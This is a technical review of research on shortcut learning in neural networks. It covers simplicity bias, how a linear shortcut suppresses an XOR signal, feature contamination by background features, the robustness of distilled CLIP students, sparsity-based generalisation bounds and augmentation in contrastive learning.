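Both skews can arise when the two features are equally easy to learn. In photographs they often aren't, since a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They define a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best possible use of it. A linear feature needs one threshold, while a "5-slab" feature, on which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled either the simplest feature or all the complex ones across the test examples.

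When all features predicted the label perfectly, networks relied entirely on the simplest one. Shuffling the other features made no difference, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. The same happened with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

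Once a shortcut fits every training example, little gradient remains for learning anything else. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the weights on a 3-slab feature barely move from their starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for such networks.

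A perfect correlation also leaves the intended task ambiguous, because the training data is consistent with using either feature. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a language model fine-tuned to distinguish Spanish code from English prose then classified English code and Spanish prose by language rather than by whether the text was code.

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. They combined a linear feature that could predict only 95% of labels with 7-slab features that could predict all of them. The networks still didn't use the 7-slab features and reached a test accuracy of about 95%. Their training accuracy, however, was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions to the linear feature in a way that doesn't generalise, which looks like memorisation. If the networks did memorise these exceptions,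 the exceptions may then have provided too little gradient for learning the 7-slab features.

### An XOR signal beside a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting rules out this explanation. They use online training, in which every step draws a fresh batch of examples, so memorising an example's noise has no benefit.

Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is again the XOR of the first two coordinates, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. The third coordinate, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals y with probability 1 − λ. Examples where x₃ = y form the majority group, and those where x₃ = −y form the minority group. The remaining d − 3 coordinates are random.

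The network's output is the average of a·ReLU⟨w, x⟩ over its neurons. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss trains both the filter w and the output weight a. Each filter has a shortcut weight w_sp on x₃ and a signal weight w_sig on the first two coordinates. For a neuron with positive a, the signal weight lies along (1, −1), because the positive class consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For a neuron with negative a, it lies along (1, 1).

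*SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved that, without the shortcut, the same kind of network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

### How the shortcut gets ahead

At the start of training the output is close to zero, so every example pushes equally hard. The average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, and a neuron responds to about half of all inputs. The average push on its shortcut weight is therefore proportional to

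a · (½ − λ)

The push on the signal weight is much smaller, because inputs containing (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally common, have the same label and push the filter in opposite directions. If the neuron responds to both, the pushes cancel. A net push remains only when the neuron responds to one and not the other. This happens when its response to all the other coordinates is so close to zero that the signal weight determines whether the neuron responds. At the start, the signal weight is about 1/√d of the filter's length, so this happens for only about one input in √d.

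In the first phase of LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to have the same sign as its output weight a. This takes very few steps, about √(log d / d)/η for learning rate η, because the shortcut weight starts small compared with a.

Then both weights grow exponentially, because a larger a speeds up the growth of w_sp and vice versa. (If the output weights were fixed, as in Kou and colleagues' network, the shortcut weight would grow at a steady rate.) The signal weight can also grow exponentially at this stage, since nothing suppresses it yet. But the shortcut has a head start of about √d, and after about log log(d)/η steps it determines the network's prediction on nearly every input.

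### How it holds the signal back

During the rest of training, the shortcut suppresses the growth of the signal in two ways.

One concerns the ReLU. When the shortcut weight is much larger than the rest of the filter, x₃ alone determines whether the neuron responds. A neuron with positive a then responds to both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) if x₃ = 1, and to neither if x₃ = −1. Either way, the two pushes on the signal weight almost cancel. For a given x₃, the same neurons always respond, so the output is linear in x₁ and x₂, and no linear function helps with XOR. As w_sp² grows, the signal weight affects whether the neuron responds on an exponentially small share of inputs.

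LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that nearly all majority examples have a margin of about γ, and nearly all minority examples have a margin of about −γ. As γ grows, the majority examples stop contributing much to training. Minority examples still produce large gradients because the network gets them badly wrong. But the network learns little of the signal from them, because their gradients on the signal weight come in opposing pairs, and what remains after cancellation shrinks like e^(−γ).

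The shortcut's own growth slows down as well. At each step w_sp changes by about

η · w_sp · ( 1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) )

This is zero when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the log-odds that the shortcut is right. Fully trained features in Chen and colleagues' linear model converge to the same kind of value.

The theorem applies when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. It also requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, a wide network and large batches. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. Without the shortcut, that many steps would be enough for the network to learn XOR, and the large batches provide more data than it would need.

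Overall training accuracy hides the failure. When λ = 0.01, a network that follows the shortcut is right on 99% of examples like those it was trained on, but wrong on nearly every example where the shortcut misleads.

The condition on λ comes from the shortcut's growth rule. The proof follows training until γ is about log log d. By then, the majority examples' push on the shortcut weight has fallen to about 1/log d, while the minority examples push the other way with a strength of about λ. If λ were larger than 1/log d, the shortcut would stop growing before that point.

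The theorem requires large batches and a small learning rate, which may matter in practice because they remove most of the randomness from SGD. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that this randomness is useful, because networks rely less on shortcuts when the learning rate is larger and the batches smaller, and get no such benefit from training on the full dataset at each step. The theorem may therefore describe a particularly unfavourable way of training. It also depends on inputs of ±1, which allow LaBonte and Muthukumar to write the gradients exactly. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) studies XOR with normally distributed inputs, some of which lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, but it does not include a shortcut.

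### Weaker shortcuts

LaBonte and Muthukumar tested larger values of λ in simulations with d = 100, batches of 5,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.05. In networks with 10 neurons, the signal could overtake the shortcut if λ was large enough. Several neurons began to learn the signal around step 500. The network had split into two groups, since these neurons had small shortcut weights while those with large shortcut weights had small signal weights. The shortcut weights rose and later fell, but not to zero.

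In networks with 50 neurons, the minority group's average margin was strongly negative at small λ. It recovered at larger λ, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

The simulations fall far short of the theorem's conditions, which, ignoring constants, would require more than log⁵(100) ≈ 2,000 neurons and around ten billion examples per batch. The results at small λ therefore suggest that suppression also happens in much smaller networks.

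LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that at larger λ the shortcut weight overshoots its balance point and then shrinks, which gives the signal a chance to grow. It is not clear that events happen in this order. For a small learning rate, the growth rule above brings the shortcut weight up to the balance point without overshooting, as does their own simplified model. In that model, a growing signal also pushes the shortcut weight down, so the shortcut weight could be falling in the simulations because the network is learning the signal.

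### An idealised crossing time

The simplified model has a single neuron with |a| = w_sp. When the signal weight is negligible, the shortcut weight settles at √γ*, where γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). At that point a majority example pushes with strength λ and a minority example with strength 1 − λ. Weighted by how common they are, the average push is 2λ(1 − λ). The signal weight then grows exponentially at the rate

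R = 2λ(1 − λ) · γ*

and it catches up with the shortcut weight after a time of about

log( √γ* / w_sig(0) ) / R

where one unit of time is 1/η steps. Starting from a signal weight of 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| λ | Shortcut weight √γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.09 | 59.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the crossing for λ = 0.1 should come after about 250 steps. But the signal stays suppressed in the run LaBonte and Muthukumar plot for λ = 0.1.

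Timing could explain some of the difference. Time in the formula starts once the shortcut has reached its final weight, which takes a while, and the initial signal weight may be smaller than 0.01. For λ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the initial signal weight adds 5.8 units of time. But timing doesn't explain the effect of λ. The formula gives almost the same crossing time for 0.1 and 0.3, and a weak shortcut also takes longer to reach its final weight. The signal should therefore win no sooner at λ = 0.3 than at 0.1, whereas in the simulations a larger λ allows it to win.

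The idealisation leaves out interactions between neurons, and it treats an upper limit on the signal's growth as the actual growth. The second simplification is probably more serious. In the idealised neuron, every example pushes the signal weight upwards. In the full network, the pushes from opposite inputs nearly cancel once x₃ controls the ReLU, so the signal can grow far more slowly than the limit allows. This explanation would also fit the simulations better, because a weak shortcut settles at a smaller weight, which leaves more inputs on which the signal can still affect whether a neuron responds. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis of constant λ open.

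### Experiments with other Boolean signals

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already found much of this by experiment, in tasks where the complexity of both features could vary. In its main set of tasks, each feature is a parity, the product of k coordinates that are each +1 or −1. XOR is the case k = 2, up to sign, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut is the case k = 1. At the start of training, each additional coordinate in the product divides the push on the feature by about √d, where d is the total number of coordinates. This matches the head start in the later proof.

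Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on fresh data and measured how long the networks took to learn the signal. Learning took longer when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The delay was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then rose sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the signal slowed learning considerably. On limited training sets, slower learning also meant lower final accuracy.

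But the networks did eventually learn the signal perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts such a delay. If one part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs nearly zero, the gradient for learning the signal falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without a shortcut. That is 36% for λ = 0.1 and 4% for λ = 0.01, so learning slows but does not stop.

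This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which covers only a limited number of steps. Qiu and colleagues also assume that some neurons remain free of the shortcut, so the pushes on those neurons' signal weights needn't cancel, whereas in the theorem every neuron acquires a large shortcut weight.

Qiu and colleagues also found that separate neurons learned the two features. For image tasks, they checked this by retraining the last layer once for the signal and once for the shortcut. Very few neurons had large weights both times. This helps explain why retraining the last layer works, since it can reduce the shortcut neurons' weights and leave the others unchanged. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed the same separation, but only in simulations.

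The shortcut neurons usually survived after the network had learned the signal. The shortcut gradually faded when it agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, but remained when the correlation was strong, even with regularisation. The logistic loss explains why. Before the network has learned the signal, the best contribution from the shortcut is log((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 for λ = 0.1. As the signal's contribution grows, the best value falls towards half of that, 1.1, as in the four-point task. Qiu and colleagues' formula for the loss keeps the value above this limit at any finite level of confidence in the signal, so the shortcut should be even more persistent than they suggest when they describe the value as falling to zero once the network is completely confident.

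Methods that try to correct a network's reliance on the shortcut without group labels depend on the order in which the network learns the two features. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority group, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. Qiu and colleagues found that such methods could identify the minority group in the parity tasks, where the network learns the shortcut well before the signal.

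Methods that give extra weight to a first network's mistakes failed on "staircase" features, which depend on the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network learns the terms of such a sum one after another, so it makes progress on the signal and the shortcut at the same time. The first network's mistakes therefore matched the minority group poorly. Fewer than half of the examples in each set were also in the other, and giving the mistakes extra weight didn't improve accuracy on the worst group. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network also has to train at least until the shortcut dominates its predictions, or its mistakes may be little help in identifying the minority examples.

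## Networks also absorb background features unrelated to the label

A ReLU network can learn a background feature that carries no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a two-layer network and called the effect **feature contamination**. The network does badly when the background changes because the same neurons respond to both the background and the signal. This happens in their model without any spurious correlations, which researchers usually blame for out-of-distribution failures.

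### Data without a shortcut

Each input combines d₀ features. Every feature j is a fixed vector mⱼ of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The core features are the invariant ones:

x = Σ (core) y·zⱼ·mⱼ + Σ zⱼ·mⱼ

The strengths zⱼ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, except that the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 at test time.

This set-up removes the causes of failure in the earlier models. The background features are independent of the label, so they offer no shortcut. The core features determine the label perfectly, and the sign of an input's inner product with their sum always matches the label. Because the two groups of features are perpendicular, a network could ignore the background without losing any of the core. Training is online, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, so memorising doesn't help.

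The network has m ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at +1/m or −1/m. It trains on the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Weight decay also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

### How one neuron picks up the background

When a neuron has a positive output weight, each input x that activates it moves its filter along x for the positive class and along −x for the negative class. At first the neuron responds to some inputs from both classes. The updates raise its response to inputs similar to the positive examples and lower its response to inputs similar to the negative ones. Eventually its response to most negative-class inputs falls below zero, and the ReLU switches the neuron off for them.

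Zhang and colleagues call this **activation asymmetry**. They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons soon respond to nearly every input from one class and almost none from the other. The starting weights are so small that this happens before most of the learning.

The asymmetry changes which features the neuron learns. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of positive-class and negative-class inputs that activate it, and let z̄ be the average strength of a feature. If no single feature has much effect on whether the neuron responds, the average pushes early in training are proportional to

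- background feature: ½ · z̄ · (p₊ − p₋)
- core feature: ½ · z̄ · (p₊ + p₋)

The background term has a minus sign because the background feature is the same in both classes, so their examples push the filter in opposite directions along that feature. A core feature changes sign with the label, so examples from both classes push the filter in the same direction.

Suppose the neuron responds to 99% of the positive class and 1% of the negative class, and the average strength is 0.5. The push is ½ × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.245 on a background feature and ½ × 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.25 on a core feature, so the neuron learns the background almost as fast as the core feature. A linear neuron has no cut-off, so every input moves its filter, and p₊ and p₋ both equal 1. Its background push is therefore zero, while its core push is 0.5. Chen and colleagues' theorem about invariant and spurious features assumes a linear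 activation, so this effect could not appear there.

Neurons with a negative output weight respond mostly to the negative class, and their background weights also grow in the positive direction. Weight decay doesn't prevent this when it is weak compared with the gradient, and the theorem doesn't cover stronger decay.

The background push is also proportional to z̄, the background feature's average strength in the training data. A background feature whose strength averaged zero would get almost no push in this calculation, so contamination here depends on the average being nonzero.

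### What a background shift does to the neuron

The neuron adds up its core and background contributions before the ReLU acts on the total. Suppose the core features contribute 1.0 on average for the positive class, and the background features contribute 0.7 in training. (The background contribution is smaller because the neuron learned little about the background before it specialised.)

| Input | Core | Background | Total | Response after ReLU |
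|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, positive class | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| Training, negative class | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Test, positive class, background reversed | +1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test, positive class, background reversed and doubled | +1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the third row, the core features are as strong as before, but the response has fallen from 1.7 to 0.3. In the last row, the neuron does not activate, so the network loses the core signal that this neuron would have passed on.

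Zhang and colleagues prove that the ReLU network's loss on the training distribution tends to zero as the number of features grows, while its OOD loss stays constant up to logarithmic factors. In a linear network, the background weights remain about as small as their random starting values. Zhang and colleagues don't write out a proof that the linear network has a low OOD loss, but they say it follows from a simpler version of the same analysis.

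These theorems are about loss, and error rates can behave differently. In the paper's simulations, the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and the background strengths are uniform between −1 and 0 at test time. Every positive-class test input is then the negation of a possible negative-class training input. A positive neuron that is inactive on 99% of negative-class training inputs must respond to 99% of positive-class test inputs, though only weakly. By the same symmetry, a negative neuron that responds to 99% of its own class in training is inactive on 99% of positive-class test inputs. If most neurons are this one-sided, the output should nearly always have the right sign, so the network should become less confident but stay about as accurate. A background that shifts further, as in the last row of the table, could cause errors.

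The theorem also assumes fewer background features than core features, by a factor of about log d₀. Its bound on the OOD loss omits factors of that size, so the loss may shrink slowly as the number of features grows.

The simulations used 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons. The ReLU network's training loss quickly approached zero but its OOD loss stayed high, while both losses became small for a linear network. Contamination also appeared with three other activation functions, with a different training algorithm, and when the label depended non-linearly on the core features.

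In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained the network to output the core strengths themselves, which would be an ideal representation for OOD generalisation. The ReLU network still absorbed the background features. If real networks behave the same way, even an excellent training target won't make a network robust.

### Copying a robust network

Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on real images through **representation distillation**, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's internal outputs. Most of the teachers were versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match web images with their captions and is unusually robust to changes in the data. Each student had its teacher's architecture but started from random weights. It was trained only on the task's training images, and its loss was the squared distance between its output and the teacher's.

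To compare the two, the experimenters froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs, and tested the classifier on familiar and shifted data. They used six teachers and eight shift datasets, five of which were alternative test sets for ImageNet. All but one of the teachers were CLIP models. The exception, used for the iWildCam wildlife photographs, was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. DomainNet contains photographs, clipart, paintings and sketches, and the experimenters held out the sketches for testing.

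| Teacher and task | In distribution: teacher | In distribution: student | OOD: teacher | OOD: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
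| CLIP ViT-B/16, Camelyon17 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, iWildCam (macro F1) | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

The ImageNet OOD figures are averages over the five test sets. On these sets, the students did better than ordinary networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, but closed only about half of the gap between those networks and the teachers.

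Zhang and colleagues say that distillation succeeded because the students matched their teachers in distribution. The students did match in the four ImageNet ResNet cases and on Camelyon17, but not in the other three cases. On iWildCam, the student trailed its teacher by 17.0 points in distribution and 18.6 points out of distribution. The evidence for a separate OOD problem therefore comes mainly from the four ResNets, which trailed their teachers by less than one point in distribution and by 8 to 12 points out of distribution.

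### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment shows that matching a robust representation on the training images isn't enough. It doesn't measure how much contamination contributed.

Spurious correlations could explain the gap, because a student can match a teacher's outputs using different features. If a teacher recognises cows by their shape and most training photographs of cows show grass, the student can reproduce much of the teacher's output by detecting grass. Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that any spurious correlation in the teacher's outputs should affect teacher and student alike, but in this example the correlation is in the photographs and only the student depends on it.

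The teacher may also have learned about kinds of images that the student never saw. For the four ResNets, the student's average deficit varied widely between the ImageNet test sets:

| Test set | Content | Average deficit in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected ordinary photographs | 1.1 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 6.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Drawings | 13.4 |
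| ImageNet-A | Photographs that standard networks misclassify | 13.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 15.8 |

Web images include many renditions, such as drawings and paintings, whereas ImageNet is almost entirely photographs. Zhang and colleagues rejected this as an explanation for CLIP's robustness because an earlier study had removed images resembling the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP remained robust. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with that study, then found that about 12% of the filtered data still consisted of renditions, compared with about 1% of ImageNet. CLIP trained only on natural photographs did clearly worse on renditions.

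The teacher's broader training data could well explain the deficits on drawings and paintings. It explains the deficits on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet less directly because those sets contain photographs, although CLIP's training data may still include a greater variety of photographs than ImageNet.

A third explanation, which needs neither contamination nor a shortcut, is that the training data doesn't determine the right function outside its range. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out that infinitely many data-generating processes can look the same within one range of training data and differ arbitrarily beyond it. In distillation, this means that many functions agree with the teacher on the training photographs but disagree with it on sketches. Aguilar and colleagues also found in a controlled study that having the correct features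 was necessary but not sufficient for OOD generalisation.

This argument shows that a student can fail, but it does not show which of the many possible functions the student will learn. Feature contamination is a hypothesis about which function that is, so both accounts could be right.

Other distillation results suggest that both the data and the training objective matter. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) also found that students could inherit some of CLIP's robustness from in-distribution images alone. Its own method, which adds varied artificial images, generally worked better. A teacher made robust only by data augmentation could also pass on some robustness. *CLIP-RD* (2026) improved on an earlier distillation objective by 1.1 to 2.0 points on shifted versions of ImageNet, which is small compared with the deficits in the table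 above.

### Signs of contamination in deep networks

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside trained networks. In both a ResNet and a vision transformer, most classes activated few neurons and a few classes activated many, as activation asymmetry would predict. But the later layers of the ResNet and all layers of the transformer showed this pattern even with random weights, so training can't be its only cause. A second measure gives better support for activation asymmetry. It compares a neuron's response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all classes. This measure was higher in students than in random networks, and it fell on OOD images.

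Heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction changed in a similar way. The student relied mainly on the object in familiar images, but less so in shifted ones. Its reliance on the object also fell when the experimenters altered only the style of an image, which comes close to changing the background features while leaving the core features intact. This fits the idea that a background shift reduces the response to the object, but a student that had never learned to recognise objects in the new style could produce the same heatmaps.

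A more controlled test added a brick-red border to CIFAR-10 training images, regardless of class. When the network was trained on these images, pictures of what its filters had learned contained red areas that were absent when it was trained on the originals. The network had evidently learned a feature that was useless for classification. The comparison doesn't show whether learning the border harmed the network's accuracy when the border changed.

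### Does diverse pre-training separate the features?

Even if contamination is common, networks like CLIP are less vulnerable to it. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this is because pre-training on diverse data *linearises* background features rather than removing them. The representation would still contain an image's style, for example, but in directions separate from those for its content, so a linear classifier could use the content and ignore the style.

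They examined this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the first three kinds, and CLIP received a new linear classifier trained on the same three. The experimenters then measured accuracy on sketches, and separately trained linear classifiers to tell the four kinds of image apart:

| Representation | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on sketches | Error in identifying the kind of image |
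|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

CLIP's representation separates the kinds of image more cleanly than the ordinary network's representation, but the latter still separates them with 99% accuracy. A lack of linear separability is therefore unlikely to explain the ordinary network's much lower accuracy on sketches. Detecting style with a classifier also doesn't prove that style and content occupy separate directions, which the conjecture requires.

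The other evidence is that CLIP's ResNet-50 had denser neuron activity than its student in an early block, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal. If features are separate, each should activate its own neurons, so more neurons should respond to a given image. But many other differences in training could also make activity denser.

Later results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues make the PACS comparison harder to interpret, because CLIP's web data probably included many sketches. A fairer test of linearisation would use a model pre-trained on diverse data without sketches.

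### When sparse rules generalise

If networks fail because they use too many features, a rule that uses only a few should be safer. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) proved a theorem of this kind in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their opening example is a network trained to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could have learned to detect cats, or to detect cats when the pixel is red and dogs when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only the first works when the pixel is yellow.

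Their theorem supposes that the true rule f depends on at most k of n features, and that the learner considers only rules h with the same limit. The number of training examples has to be of order

(V + k·log n)/ε

up to logarithmic factors. Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, for rules on k features. With high probability, every such rule that fits the training data then has an error of at most ε on any test distribution that meets the **overlap condition**: the features that f or h uses must have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change arbitrarily.

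The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same distribution in training and at test time, the probability of disagreement is also the same, and ordinary learning theory bounds that probability in training.

A second version allows the distributions to differ somewhat. Any combination of relevant features with probability at least ε at test time must have had at least r times that probability in training. The required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r. If r is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee.

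Contaminated networks do not meet the overlap condition. Their output depends on the background features, so they count as features h uses. In Zhang and colleagues' model, background strengths are positive in training and negative at test time, so the two distributions don't overlap and r is zero.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of their result for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few features. This version suits neural networks better. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a single direction, the sum of the core features, is enough to classify every input. A rule that used only this direction would satisfy the condition, because the background shift doesn't affect it. But a contaminated filter points partly along the background. If its core part lies along the true direction, the true and learned rules together span a pure background direction,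 along which training and test data again don't overlap.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation. A network that violates it can still classify most test inputs correctly, as the symmetry in the simulations suggests. The condition is also strict, since it counts any dependence on a feature, however slight. Even the linear network in Zhang and colleagues' theorem keeps tiny random weights on the background, so it would formally fail the condition although the shift hardly affects it.

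Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the value of sparsity with US census data. They trained linear classifiers in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. A penalty on the size of the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns a classifier used:

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
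| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifier that used nearly all the columns did about as well as the best sparse classifier in California but scored more than nine points lower in Texas. The activation asymmetry of ReLU neurons can't have caused this drop, because these classifiers are linear. Some of the extra columns may be spurious features that predict income only in California, and others may have received weight by chance. Categories that didn't occur in Texas also became columns of zeros there. The penalty limits all these problems, so the experiment supports sparsity in general rather than a particular explanation of the failure.

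The theorem doesn't provide a way to train a network that uses few directions, and Aaronson and colleagues list this as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues face a similar difficulty. In their model, restricting every training step to the space of the core features might prevent contamination, but no one yet knows how to find that space without already knowing which features are core.

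## Contrastive learning from one kind of data: the role of augmentation

When contrastive learning uses only images, each matched pair is usually two altered copies of the same photograph. Without labels, training can't favour the signal over anything else the two copies share. A network can match two copies of a car photograph by the headlight or by the gravel at the roadside. The augmentation that produces the copies largely determines which one it learns.

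### What a matched pair reinforces

In the contrastive update that Huang and colleagues derived, a matched pair x and x′ moves the filter along x in proportion to its response to x′. Without the ReLU, the average push from matched pairs is

C·w, where C is the average of x·x′ᵀ

The matrix C measures how each entry of x varies together with each entry of x′. The filter grows exponentially along directions in which the two copies vary together, and does not grow along directions in which they vary independently.

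Unmatched pairs push the filter away from responding to features that different images share. If the augmentation leaves sample noise unchanged, the noise is the same in both copies of an image but differs between images. Responding to it then lowers the loss in two ways, by making the copies more similar and different images less similar.

### Masking half of the input

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that a suitable augmentation can reverse this outcome. Their inputs have the form

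x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d perpendicular features, each of length 1. The entries of z are 1, −1 or 0, and nearly all of them are 0, so each input contains only a few features. The noise ξ is normally distributed in all d₁ dimensions of the input, and d₁ is much larger than d.

Suppose d = 1000 and d₁ = 10,000, and ignore the constants in Wen and Li's assumptions. The noise vector is about five times as long as a feature, but its inner product with any one feature is typically about 0.05, while a feature that is present contributes 1. A neuron with a threshold can therefore detect the feature easily. Wen and Li's neurons have an adjustable bias b and output zero unless the inner product of their weights with the input is larger than b in magnitude.

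The augmentation, called RandomMask, assigns each entry of x at random to one of the two copies. It sets that entry to zero in the other copy and doubles the entries that remain. The noise entries are independent, so the noise in one copy is unrelated to the noise in the other. Both copies keep the features because each feature is spread over many entries. A feature with 10,000 entries of ±0.01 still has an inner product of 1 with each copy, give or take about 0.01.

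In the matrix C, masking sets the diagonal to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. Independent noise contributes only to the diagonal, while a spread-out feature contributes almost entirely to the rest. With the numbers above, the pushes at the start of training are roughly:

| Augmentation | Along a signal direction | Along a noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 0.0026 |
| RandomMask | 0.0019 | 0 |

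Wen and Li call this effect **feature decoupling**. It works only if the features are spread out. If a feature were a single bright pixel, it would appear in only one copy, and masking would remove it along with the noise. Masking wouldn't remove a lawn that fills half of a photograph, because both copies would still show grass. The theorem therefore covers sample noise but not recurring backgrounds.

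While the bias is zero, the neurons are linear and learn a mixture of all the features. Wen and Li then raise the bias by hand to slightly above the typical response to noise, and let it grow with the weights. Each neuron then has large weights on only a few features, and for every feature, at least one neuron has a large weight on that feature alone. A linear classifier on top of this encoder needs only slightly more than d labelled examples for almost perfect accuracy. The hand-tuned bias is a weakness of the analysis, although Wen and Li report that the bias also rises by itself in simulations. Huang and colleagues later analysed contrastive learning without an adjustable bias.

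### A low loss with useless features

Without augmentation, the two members of a pair are identical. In the table, each signal direction still gets a somewhat larger push than each noise direction. As d grows, that lead shrinks and the noise directions can outnumber the signal directions by a growing factor. So in high dimensions, nearly all of a filter's length ends up in noise directions, though Wen and Li only sketch this part of the proof.

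The encoder's output for an input is then almost parallel to its output for the noise alone. No linear classifier on top of the encoder achieves meaningful accuracy, however many labelled examples it gets.

The contrastive loss still goes to almost zero, even on new data. Unlike a supervised network that has memorised its training noise, a contrastive encoder that responds to noise in general can use the noise in any new image to match two identical copies of it. Its loss on held-out images would therefore not reveal that its features are useless for classification.

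*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) showed something similar on real images. It used SimCLR, the contrastive method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2020, and added a different watermark to the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. Both copies of an image carried the same watermark. The loss quickly fell to zero once the network had learned the watermarks, but it fell much more slowly without them.

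Weak augmentation can also fail, as Huang and colleagues prove for one case of single-modality training. How much the augmentation changes the data therefore matters, as well as whether it is used at all.

### Crops and colours

Wen and Li looked for feature decoupling in standard image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the learned features looked meaningless and the representations were dense, with many neurons active for each image. When each copy of an image was a random crop resized to full size, the network learned some recognisable features but also kept a mixture of colours. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so colour helps the network match them.

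Adding random colour changes, including conversion to greyscale, removed some of the colour features. Edges and shapes became clearer, the representations formed more distinct clusters, and fewer neurons responded to each image. In supervised networks, activity was sparse whatever the augmentation, which fits the idea that labels can partly substitute for the augmentation that contrastive learning needs.

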